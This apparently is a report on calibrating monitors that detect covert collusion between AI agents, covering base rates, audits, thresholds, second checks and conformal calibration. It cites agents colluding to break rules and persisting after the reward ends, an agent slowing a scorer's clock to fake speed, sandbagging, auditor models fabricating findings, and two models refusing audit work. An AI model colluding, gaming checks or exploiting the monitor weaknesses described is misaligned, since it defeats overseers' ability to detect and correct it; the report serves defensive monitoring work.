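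The sessions used to measure the false-alarm rate would also have to be free of collusion. If the operator just assumes that ordinary traffic contains none, the measured "false-alarm rate" includes true alarms, and the correction gives an estimate of zero however much collusion there is. The false-alarm rate also changes with the mix of sessions. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged attack-like harmless sessions about three times as often as ordinary ones. If only 0.04% of sessions changed from ordinary to harmless but attack-like, its overall false-alarm rate would rise by 0.01 percentage points.

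The correction works much better where collusion is common. At a base rate of 4%, the same monitor would flag 4.56% of episodes. Even if the operator knows only that the false-alarm rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%, the estimated base rate is between 3.8% and 4.2%. So an operator may well be able to measure the rate for a risky combination of model and task even if it cannot measure the overall average.

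### Auditing episodes that raised no alarm

Checking the alarms shows how many are true, but not how much collusion the monitor missed. To estimate that, the operator has to examine a random sample of unflagged episodes. OpenAI audits current internal traffic as part of evaluating its monitors, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

In the worked example, 1,009 episodes raise an alarm each day and 98,991 don't. Suppose reviewers confirm the nine true alarms and then audit 3,000 unflagged episodes without finding anything. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged episodes could still be collusive, or about 99. The day's total could be anywhere from 9 to 108, and the monitor's recall anywhere from 8% to 100%. (In fact it missed one.)

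To show that recall is at least 50%, the operator must show that no more than nine unflagged episodes a day are collusive. This requires auditing about 33,000 unflagged episodes and finding no collusion in any of them. At five minutes each, the audits take 2,750 hours. Spread over a month, they add 1,100 audits a day, slightly more than the number of alarms the reviewers already check. The result is valid only if the rate of collusion stays about the same throughout the month.

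Random sampling wastes most of this effort on episodes where collusion is unlikely. The operator can audit more heavily where it expects collusion and weight the results to compensate. If it examines 1 in 100 episodes in some category and finds one case, that case counts as about 100 in the estimate. In the setting with hard tasks and a shared channel, only 981 episodes a day go unflagged, so reviewers could read all of them in 82 hours. The low-risk settings still need some audits because collusion may occur where the operator doesn't expect it. For example, before May 2026, few people would have thought to look on an obscure German wiki.

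Auditors' mistakes limit how accurately audits can measure the base rate. If auditors wrongly confirm 5% of honest episodes, as in the earlier example, 33,000 audits will produce about 1,650 false cases, and the operator must again subtract a large number of errors from a slightly larger total. Apparent cases therefore need a second, much more careful investigation. Auditors can also miss real collusion, and an audit that relies on reading can't put an upper bound on how often agents collude in codes that readers don't recognise.

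Covert collusion is hard to measure even in hindsight. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Why laboratory rates are not base rates

Experiments often find very high rates of collusion. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang had pairs of agents check each other's work over many rounds. They saw collusion in 94% of runs across 10 models, according to Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), which uses the same game to study what happens once collusion has formed.

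The game gives both agents a reason to break a rule. Each agent checks its own piece of code, then accepts or rejects the other's verdict. The rule is that an agent may accept only after reading the other's complete log. The log is at least 2,000 characters long, but the agents can send each other only 200 characters at a time for two turns, so following the rule means always rejecting. However, an agent earns 10 points for correctly judging whether the other did the task properly, which usually favours accepting. A round counts as collusive if both agents accept.

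Nobody told the agents to collude, so the 94% is good evidence that incentives alone can lead agents to collude. It would be meaningless as a base rate, because the researchers put every pair in a situation that rewards collusion. When Cahyono ran the game with no reward, 45 pairs from three models played 10 rounds each, and no round was collusive. It also isn't obvious that the collusion is covert. One pair openly proposed in their chat to accept each other's work because the full logs wouldn't fit.

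That zero calls for the same caution as OpenAI's. If all 450 rounds were independent, the upper limit on the rate would be about 0.7%. But rounds played by the same pair share a history, and if each pair counts as one independent observation, the limit is 3/45, or 6.7%.

Laboratory rates are useful as conditional rates, which measure how often agents collude in a given setting. An operator's overall base rate is the sum, over all settings, of each setting's share of episodes times its collusion rate. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an operator's episodes combines an impossible rule with a reward for ignoring it, and 94% of those involve collusion. They would add 0.0094 percentage points to the base rate, nearly all of the 0.01% base rate in the worked example. If such episodes were 1 in a million, they would add a hundredth of that. The operator can take the 94% from the experiment, at least for agents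 and tasks like those tested, but can only get the share from its own records.

An operator would also need to know its agents' histories. Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs of agents per model after they had begun to collude, then told the agents that the reward had stopped. They kept colluding in 56%, 100% and 97% of later rounds, depending on the model. Wiping both agents' memory ended the collusion.

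These percentages describe pairs that had already colluded twice within 10 rewarded rounds. Pairs that were slower to start might also have stopped sooner, so the figures may overstate how persistent collusion is. Even so, two episodes with the same model, task and incentives can carry very different risks if the agents in one of them remember being rewarded for colluding. An operator that fixes a bad incentive shouldn't assume that the base rate immediately drops to zero unless it also clears the agents' memory.

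## Where should the threshold sit, given the cost of misses and the time of reviewers?

The best threshold depends on how common collusion is and on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### The slope rule

Let M be the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. With base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f, the average cost per episode is:

cost = b × (1 − r) × M + (1 − b) × f × A

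If the operator lowers the threshold a little, recall rises by Δr and the false-alarm rate by Δf. This saves b × Δr × M in misses and adds (1 − b) × Δf × A in false alarms, so it is worth doing as long as:

Δr / Δf > (1 − b) / b × A / M

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which is usually steep near the bottom-left corner and flattens toward the right. The operator should keep lowering the threshold until the slope falls to the value on the right side, which is the odds against collusion times the cost of a false alarm, divided by the cost of a miss.

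The slope of the ROC curve at a threshold is also the likelihood ratio of a score at that threshold. If 1 in 10,000 episodes is collusive and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule gives a slope of 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when a score is more than about 10 times as likely under collusion as without it. An episode at the threshold has only a 0.1% chance of being collusive, but an operator that considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should be willing to check 1,000 such episodes to find one case.

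(The worked example's likelihood ratio of 90 is an average over all alarms, including those with very high scores. The slope rule is about the weakest alarm that is still worth raising.)

The table shows four thresholds for 100,000 episodes a day, 10 of them collusive. The medium threshold is the monitor from the worked example, and the other three are invented. The last three columns give the daily harm, measured in false alarms, under three assumptions about how many false alarms one miss equals.

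| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Misses | Miss = 100 | Miss = 1,000 | Miss = 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very high | 30% | 0.01% | 10 | 7 | 710 | 7,010 | 70,010 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 100 | 4 | **500** | 4,100 | 40,100 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,100 | **2,000** | 11,000 |
| Low | 95% | 5% | 5,000 | 0.5 | 5,050 | 5,500 | **10,000** |

The slope between the high and medium thresholds is 0.30 / 0.009, or about 33, which is above 10, so the operator should lower the threshold to medium. The slope between medium and low is only 1.25, so the operator should not lower it further.

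When a condition is rare, the best threshold can miss most cases. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* applies the rule to a disease for which a missed case means losing half a year of life and a false positive means losing a tenth of that. If 10% of people have the disease, the best threshold finds 80% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 17%. If 1% have it, the best threshold for the same test finds only 42%, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

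When the base rate is low enough or high enough, the best policy is to ignore the monitor. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) studied a detector for network break-ins, assuming that a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. The lowest-cost policy is to never respond to an alarm if fewer than about 1 session in 15 million is an intrusion, and to treat every session as an intrusion if more than about 1 in 140 is. In a simulated air force network with 43 attacks in 660,000 sessions, the best setting had a recall of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 0.015%.

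This is a reason to use different thresholds in different settings. Suppose again that all 10 colluding episodes occur among 1,000 in which agents have hard tasks and a shared channel. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the required slope is about 0.1, and the low threshold gives the smallest total loss of the four. If a miss were as bad as 2,000, reading all 1,000 episodes would reduce the loss further. Among the other 99,000 episodes, the very high threshold would be best if the base rate were 1 in a million.

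### When the costs and the base rate are guesses

If each false alarm takes one five-minute review, treating a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm equates it with about 83 hours of staff time. That seems low for a serious incident. METR (2026) estimates that it spent roughly $400,000 in API credits just to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. At $50 an hour, a review costs about $4, so that sum would have paid for about 96,000 reviews. But most collusion is probably much less harmful. If 1 colluding episode in 100 did damage on that scale and the others did almost none, the average miss would cost about as much as 1,000 reviews.

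The threshold should depend on how much harm an alarm can still prevent. In the general version of the rule in *Finding the Optimal Threshold*, M is the cost of a miss minus the cost of a case that the test catches. If the agents have already done most of the damage by the time the alarm comes, this difference is small and the threshold should be higher.

The operator doesn't need precise figures, because the medium threshold is the best of the four in the table whenever a miss is as bad as 300 to 8,000 false alarms. When collusion is rare, the base rate and the harm from a miss affect the choice only through their product, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect.

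An operator that is unsure of the base rate should set the threshold using the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, because the expected cost of any given threshold changes linearly with the base rate. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 90% chance that the base rate is 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 10,000, so the operator should set the threshold for that rate even though it believes the true rate is something else. A small chance of frequent collusion can therefore largely determine the threshold.

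### Three rules for choosing a threshold

Minimising expected cost is one of three common rules for setting the threshold. The Neyman–Pearson rule sets a maximum false-alarm rate and seeks the highest recall within it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best test at any given false-alarm rate flags the episodes with the highest likelihood ratios. *ROC Curves and AUC* notes that the slope rule rests on the same result, so the two rules choose points on the same curve. The third rule fixes the number of reviews. For example, staff might read the 100 highest-scoring episodes every day, whatever their scores.

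An operator can set a false-alarm budget without estimating the base rate or the harm from each kind of error, and can check it on honest episodes alone. This makes it a good rule for comparing monitors. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) sets each threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent has no hidden side task. A budget is also defensible when false alarms harm someone other than the operator, such as a customer whose agents are stopped or a firm wrongly accused of price-fixing. The operator can then promise to limit wrongful alarms, although keeping that promise in deployment is a separate problem.

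A false-alarm budget set as a fixed rate can be far too loose or too strict for the volume of traffic. A 5% rate produces 50 false alarms on 1,000 honest runs. On 100,000 honest runs a day, it produces 5,000 a day, which take about 417 hours to read at five minutes each.

Fixing the number of reviews avoids this problem and is sensible when the only response to an alarm is for someone to read the episode. Designers of security tools have often neglected reviewers' time. *After the Breach* (2024) examined 11 systems for detecting and analysing intrusions and found that only one treated analysts' time as a parameter.

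A review quota can hide a drop in recall, because reviewers stay equally busy. With 100 reviews a day, the operator in the table would be close to the high threshold and catch about 6 of the 10 cases. If traffic doubled and the base rate stayed the same, the operator would have to raise the threshold to stay at 100 reviews, and recall would drop below 60%. With a fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the number of alarms would double, and the operator would notice.

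By setting a quota, the operator also implicitly decides how much reviewer time it is worth spending to find one more case, and it can work out that figure and question it. Going from the high to the medium threshold takes about 900 more reviews a day and finds three more cases, which is 300 reviews or 25 hours per case. Going from medium to low takes about 4,000 more reviews and finds another half a case, which is 8,000 reviews or 667 hours per case. An operator that can't put a figure on the harm from a miss can probably still say whether it would spend 25 hours to find one more colluding group, and if it would, it should hire more reviewers.

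Because costs and base rates are so uncertain, a quota makes most sense for human review and a false-alarm budget for automatic action. The operator can then use the cost calculation to check whether the quota or the budget is badly out of line with their priorities.

### Different thresholds for different responses

A monitor can have several thresholds, each triggering a different response. Wrongly keeping a full record of an honest episode does almost no harm, but wrongly stopping the agents may waste a day's work. The slope rule gives a threshold for each response. The table again assumes a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and treats a miss as equivalent to 1,000 human reviews. The costs are only illustrative.

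| Response | Cost if the episode is honest, in human reviews | Likelihood ratio needed | Chance of collusion at the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep a full log | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001% |
| Automated review | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Human review | 1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Stop the agents | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

The operator should keep a full log unless the evidence favours honesty by more than 10 to 1. It should stop the agents only when the evidence favours collusion by at least 1,000 to 1, though about ten of every eleven stops right at that threshold would still be mistaken. The calculation assumes that every response prevents the whole harm, which overstates the value of logging, because a log prevents nothing until someone reads it.

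OpenAI uses graded responses of this kind. It sorts its internal alerts by severity, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that moderate ones went to its safety-oversight and incident-response teams. It also monitors agents that customers run through its API and can stop their conversations automatically. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means someone needs to review the agent's actions. It does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent went against its instructions.

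According to this documentation, the API has no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so a false alarm can lose all the work in progress. The monitor also runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor stops the agent, and stopping does not undo it. Both are reasons to require a higher likelihood ratio before stopping an agent. An operator could lower that requirement by pausing agents so that they can continue after a quick check.

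For some requests, OpenAI's monitor can send an alert but can't automatically stop the conversation. It doesn't cover requests made through Chat Completions, an older interface. An operator that relies on automatic stops needs to know which of its agents the monitor can stop.

### Checking the alarms a second time

Automated review can reduce the number of alarms that people have to read. In the worked example, the monitor raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. Suppose a second monitor with the same 90% recall and 1% false-alarm rate checks each alarm, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. It keeps about 8 of the true alarms and about 10 of the false ones, which raises precision from 0.9% to 45%.

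An alarm from either monitor multiplies the odds of collusion by 90, so alarms from both multiply them by 8,100. This holds only if the second monitor is no more likely to flag an honest episode that the first one flagged than any other honest episode. If it repeats half of the first monitor's mistakes, about 500 of the 1,000 false alarms remain, plus 1% of the rest, and precision is only 1.6%.

Two monitors that read the same evidence are likely to make the same mistakes, because some honest episodes look like collusion. For example, any monitor that reads agents' messages may flag two agents that legitimately coordinate through a private channel. A second monitor that examines something different, such as whether prices moved, is less likely to flag them. The operator should measure the second monitor's false-alarm rate on honest episodes that the first one flagged, since its rate on ordinary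 traffic could be 1% whether or not it reads the same evidence as the first.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used Anthropic's Opus 5 to judge whether agents oversold their success or weakened oversight in 8,600 real coding sessions. While developing the judge's instructions, the team gave every case Opus 5 had marked as severe to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which first wrote the best case that the agent had done nothing wrong and then decided whether to overturn the verdict. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions. Using another developer's model and making it argue the other side should both reduce the mistakes the two models share, though neither guarantees independence. In the final results, about 2% of sessions in a public dataset had severe cases of each behaviour, while the team's own sessions had almost none.

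A badly trained checker can have the opposite effect. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI auditors to find hidden behaviours in other models. With two simple reward schemes, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. To keep false positives low, the researchers had to include models without hidden behaviours in the training. A checker rewarded only for finding problems may well confirm most of the alarms it sees.

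Even an independent second monitor discards 0.9 true alarms a day while removing 990 false ones. Using it as a filter is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is less harmful than 1,100 false alarms. If a miss is more harmful than that, the operator can keep every alarm and use the second monitor to decide which ones people read first.

A second monitor can also add alarms. Ulvila and Gaffney compared responding only when two independent detectors agree with responding when either raises an alarm. For their simulated air force network, they found that responding to either was best and cut the expected cost to less than a third of that of a single detector. Requiring both was best only when fewer than about 1 session in 400,000 was an intrusion. The same choice applies to the monitors in the worked example:

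| Rule | Misses a day | False alarms a day | Cost, miss = 100 | Cost, miss = 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First monitor only | 1 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| Both must flag | 1.9 | 10 | 200 | 19,010 |
| Either may flag | 0.1 | 1,990 | 2,000 | 2,990 |

At a miss worth 1,000 false alarms, the three rules cost nearly the same, between 1,910 and 2,090.

### How well AI reviewers do

The check in the worked example is better than those in published tests on agents' logs. In October 2026, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested five models as auditors: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models read logs from a dataset called MALT and looked for reward hacking, where an agent cheats on its task, and sandbagging, where it hides what it can do. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking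 and around 80% of the sandbagging. (Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the work.)

In an earlier test on the same data, METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) reported that the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at a 5% false-alarm rate. METR chose 5% because that was roughly how much its researchers had time to review during an evaluation.

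Suppose an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate checks the 1,009 alarms from the worked example. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it keeps about 7 true alarms and 50 false ones, which raises precision from 0.9% to about 13%. People could read the remaining 57 in under five hours. If the same auditor checked all 100,000 episodes by itself, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day.

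Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors don't seem feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case, because trying to catch more cases also produces more false alarms. They consider the auditors extremely useful for estimating the average rate of misbehaviour, but this holds only when misbehaviour is fairly common, since even a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would be much larger than a base rate like 0.01%.

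These catch rates may also overstate how often monitors would catch collusion. Most of the sandbagging in MALT came from models that METR had told to misbehave, and METR warns that such examples are often obvious. It also found no severe natural cases of sandbagging. Hiding the agents' reasoning from the monitor made sandbagging noticeably harder to detect, and an operator watching another firm's agents usually wouldn't be able to see that reasoning.

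Some errors were surprisingly basic. In one run, an agent slowed the scorer's clock by a factor of a thousand so that its code would look faster. It described the trick in a code comment, yet the monitor gave the run a suspicion score of zero. METR also found that monitors asked for a score from 0 to 10 rarely used the values in between. If nearly every episode gets a 0 or a 10, the operator has hardly any thresholds to choose from, whatever the slope rule recommends.

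It is still unknown whether an AI auditor is too lenient toward other models from the same company, and Hall and Thompson have only begun to study the question. As one warning sign, they quote the July investigation's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

### How people cope with rare cases

Human reviewers also behave differently as alarms pile up. Staff in security operations centres, who watch company networks for attacks, have worked with low precision for years. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, about one-ninetieth of the precision in the worked example. The survey's measures of alert fatigue include the share of alerts on which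 nobody reaches a decision. Those alerts are effectively misses, even though the detector worked.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they look at every item. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Experience doesn't prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

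Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from other items about as well, but demand more evidence before reporting one. Under the slope rule, this shift is right if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. An operator who considers a miss far worse wants reviewers to keep a lower threshold, and may have to tell them so.

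Reviewers miss more true cases when those cases are rare, so a second check can help them find more collusion even though it discards some true alarms. At 0.9% precision, about 1 alarm in 112 is true. If reviewers miss 30% of true cases, as in Wolfe's experiment, they confirm 6.3 of the 9 true alarms a day. An independent check leaves 8.1 true alarms, and nearly half of all the remaining alarms are true. If reviewers now miss only 7%, they confirm 7.5. But if the check repeats half of the first monitor's mistakes, true cases are still rare among the remaining alarms, and reviewers who still miss 30% confirm only 5.7, fewer than with no second check.

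These miss rates come from searching pictures, and reading agents' logs may be different, likely in how much feedback reviewers get. Caruso and colleagues describe several studies in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead counted more borderline items as targets when real ones became rare. Reviewers who dismiss a true alarm about collusion will usually not learn of their mistake, so they could become either more or less willing to flag borderline cases.

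Operators can measure that drift, and perhaps counteract it, by planting known colluding episodes among the alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback improved detection. The bursts also led searchers to raise more false alarms, which is acceptable if preventing one miss justifies hundreds of reviews.

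## How can a promised false-alarm rate be made to hold in deployment?

To keep a promised false-alarm rate of 1%, an operator has to find the score that only 1% of future honest episodes will exceed. The operator can estimate that score from honest episodes already collected. The estimate is guaranteed only if future episodes resemble the collected ones, and with AI agents they often don't.

### Setting the threshold from honest episodes

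The standard procedure is split-conformal calibration, which splits the honest episodes into one part for training the monitor and another for calibrating it.

1. Train the monitor on the first part, then stop changing it.
2. Score each of the m episodes in the second part.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
4. For a false-alarm rate α, use the score at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
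5. Raise an alarm on any new episode with a higher score.

With 999 calibration episodes and a rate of 1%, the threshold is at position 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, counting from the lowest score, which makes it the tenth-highest score. If nothing distinguishes a new honest episode from those 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 1%.

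This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration episodes and the new one is equally probable. Independent episodes from the same source satisfy this assumption, but an episode with a new kind of task may not.

The false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on how well the monitor detects collusion. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that a weak scoring rule can be perfectly calibrated and still find very little. A monitor that scored every episode at random would still have a 1% false-alarm rate, but it would catch only 1% of the collusion. The guarantee also covers only the average rate across honest episodes, so agents that legitimately use a private channel may still raise far more false alarms than the rest.

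### An average guarantee and a high-confidence one

The promised 1% is an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, but the operator draws only one and may use it for months. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the true false-alarm rate depends on which sample is drawn. Across samples of 999 episodes, the rate follows a beta distribution, with 95% of samples giving a rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%. At 100,000 episodes a day, that range is about 500 to 1,700 false alarms daily. Even with 1,600 calibration episodes, there is about a 3% chance that the true rate is above 1.5%.

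In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested the simple method of choosing the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of the sample. Across 1,000 simulated data sets, about half of the thresholds had an actual false-alarm rate above 5%.

A high-confidence guarantee limits the chance of such bad luck. The operator picks a small probability δ, say 5%, and chooses the threshold so that the true rate exceeds α with at most that probability. This requires a minimum number of honest episodes, n. The strictest threshold the sample can support is its highest score. Let t be the score that a share α of all honest episodes exceed. The highest score in the sample is too low only if all n scores fall below t. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so for independent episodes the chance is (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this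 to be at most δ gives:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The table compares this minimum with the number needed for the average guarantee, which is 1/α − 1.

| Promised false-alarm rate | Episodes for the average guarantee | Episodes for 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99,999 | 299,572 |

The last column is close to 3/α, because this is the rule of three in reverse.

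An operator with only the minimum number of episodes has to set its threshold at the highest score from an honest episode, which lowers recall. With 299 episodes, the average false-alarm rate is 1 in 300, a third of the 1% the operator was willing to accept. With 1,000 episodes it can use the fifth-highest score, for an average rate of 0.5%, and with 10,000 the 84th-highest, for 0.84%.

### Rates near 1 in 100,000

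In the worked example, where 1 in 10,000 episodes is collusive, a precision of 90% required a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Promising that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 honest episodes. The operator sees that many in three days, but someone has to establish that they are honest, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes per episode. The episodes also have to be independent. If they come in batches of 1,000 related episodes, 300,000 may provide no more information than 300 independent ones, which is barely enough to promise a false-alarm rate of 1%.

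Fitting a curve to a smaller sample and extrapolating can set the threshold too low. Suppose 1,000 honest scores look normally distributed. A normal curve puts 1 in 100,000 episodes more than about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the operator sets the threshold there. But suppose 1 honest episode in 1,000 involves legitimate private coordination and scores around 5 standard deviations above the mean. The true false-alarm rate is then about 1 in 1,000, or 100 times the promised rate. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no such episode, which would leave the operator with no sign of the problem in the data.

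Hennhöfer and colleagues' software includes a smoothed curve of this kind, but they state that it loses the finite-sample guarantee. If the sample is too small, it is safer to set no threshold and report that the promised rate cannot be achieved.

### When a good AUROC doesn't give a usable alarm

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, took this approach in tests of activation probes in four settings. None involved collusion, but the problem of setting an alarm threshold was the same:

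- Models Under Pressure: is a user's request high-stakes?
- LASR: will a model refuse a request, judging before it writes its first word?
- AgentDojo: will an agent carry out an instruction that an attacker has planted in a tool's output?
- ST-WebAgentBench: will an agent fail at a task in customer-management software?

Gao set each threshold using negative cases, meaning those without the event being monitored for, and aimed for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would not exceed 5% or 10%. The table gives the results on separate test cases for monitors that combined activations with the visible text.

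| Setting | Negative cases for calibration | AUROC | False alarms / recall, 5% budget | False alarms / recall, 10% budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Adding activations to a text-only monitor raised recall at the 5% budget from 38% to 64% in Models Under Pressure, and from 61% to 72% in LASR. These first two monitors are useful, but neither reached the 80% recall that Gao required in advance.

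ST-WebAgentBench had 23 negative cases for calibration. A threshold that limits the false-alarm rate to 5% needs 59, and one that limits it to 10% needs 29, so Gao set no threshold. Without one, the monitor raised no alarms, but it would be wrong to report that as a false-alarm rate of zero.

In AgentDojo, the monitors exceeded their 10% false-alarm budget. The combined monitor raised false alarms on 20.0% of negative test cases, and the activation-only monitor did so on 18.7% (14 of 75). Gao calculates that 14 or more would occur by chance only 0.17% of the time if calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The text-only monitor also reached 20.0%, so the problem wasn't limited to activations. The calibration and test cases used different user tasks, which may be why the threshold didn't keep false alarms to 10%.

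Another AgentDojo monitor averaged the activations over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.92. It caught none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold and four at its 10% threshold. It raised no false alarms at either, so the thresholds may have been too high for the test cases. Comparing the AUROC with these counts needs care, because the AUROC is for individual attempts, while the alarms are for cases of up to ten attempts each. Gao also labels the evidence insufficient, having required at least 40 positive cases. Still, catching none of 38 suggests a recall below about 8% at the 5% threshold, by the rule of three.

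AUROC can be high even with such a result, because a small group of negative cases can score higher than every positive one. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the operator has enough data to set a threshold, or whether the threshold will hold on new tasks.

Choosing the monitor with the best AUROC can even mean choosing the worse alarm. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a monitor specifically for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. (A similar attempt at the 5% budget failed, with recall falling from 72% to 57%.)

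### New wordings and new tasks

Mohsin and Rahman found the same weakness in monitors for collusion. They wrote each private instruction to their agents in five wordings and tested the monitor on wordings it hadn't seen in training. On the new wordings, honest agents with private instructions scored higher than expected, so a threshold calibrated in the usual way produced more false alarms than promised.

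They remedied this by calibrating on another wording left out of the monitor's training, so that the calibration scores shifted in the same way as the test scores. The actual false-alarm rate was then 1.0% for a promised 1%, and 5.6% for a promised 5%. An operator can do something similar by keeping some prompts, tasks or customers out of training and calibrating on those. This works as long as new prompts are about as unfamiliar to the monitor as the held-out ones.

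Moving a monitor to a new task is a bigger change. Mohsin and Rahman moved one between a task where a committee votes on a decision and one where a board reviews code. The monitor still ranked colluding episodes above honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994 in one direction and 0.966 in the other. But the threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% and 4.0%. For the operator with 100,000 episodes a day, this would mean 2,500 or 4,000 false alarms instead of 1,000, and up to 333 hours of daily review instead of 83.

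A much smaller change than a new task can also raise the false-alarm rate. In another of their tests, the task and the model stayed the same, but some agents received a neutral invitation to a private channel and no other special instructions. The 1% threshold then flagged 28% of about 100 honest runs.

If the monitor still ranks collusive episodes above honest ones but its threshold no longer gives the promised false-alarm rate, the operator can recalibrate the threshold on honest episodes from the new task, without any examples of collusion. If only the mix of tasks has changed, the operator can reweight the old episodes instead. Suppose code review made up 10% of the calibration sample and now makes up 50% of the traffic. Each code-review episode then gets a weight of 5, and every other episode gets a weight of about 0.56. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that weighting can't correct for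 situations missing from the sample.

### Model updates

A probe reads a particular model's internal activations, and updating the model can change what those activations mean. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and refusals, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes.

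Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of comparisons. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, the median loss of recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was between 3 and 12 percentage points, depending on what the probe was meant to detect. These recall losses were measured with the false-alarm rate held fixed, and an operator that kept its old threshold could also get more false alarms than it promised.

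The information usually survived in the updated model, but in a slightly different form. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. With this map, all 111 probes that needed repair either recovered at least half of their lost AUROC or reached an AUROC above 0.70. That standard is too loose to show that a probe works at a 1% false-alarm rate. Duan recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning, and an operator should recalibrate the threshold at the same time.

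### Collusion inside the "honest" sample

Operators will usually calibrate on ordinary traffic and assume it is honest. If the traffic contains undetected collusion, the colluding episodes probably have high scores and push the threshold up. The monitor then raises fewer false alarms than promised but also misses more collusion.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano measured this on six image data sets in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025). The monitor had to detect images from a different source, and 5% of the supposedly clean calibration images came from that source. The target false-alarm rate was 1%.

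| Calibration data | Actual false-alarm rate | Recall, relative to the first row |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contaminated | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Perfectly clean | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Top-scoring 5% deleted without checking | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Top 50 checked, only real outliers deleted | 0.8% | 1.8 |

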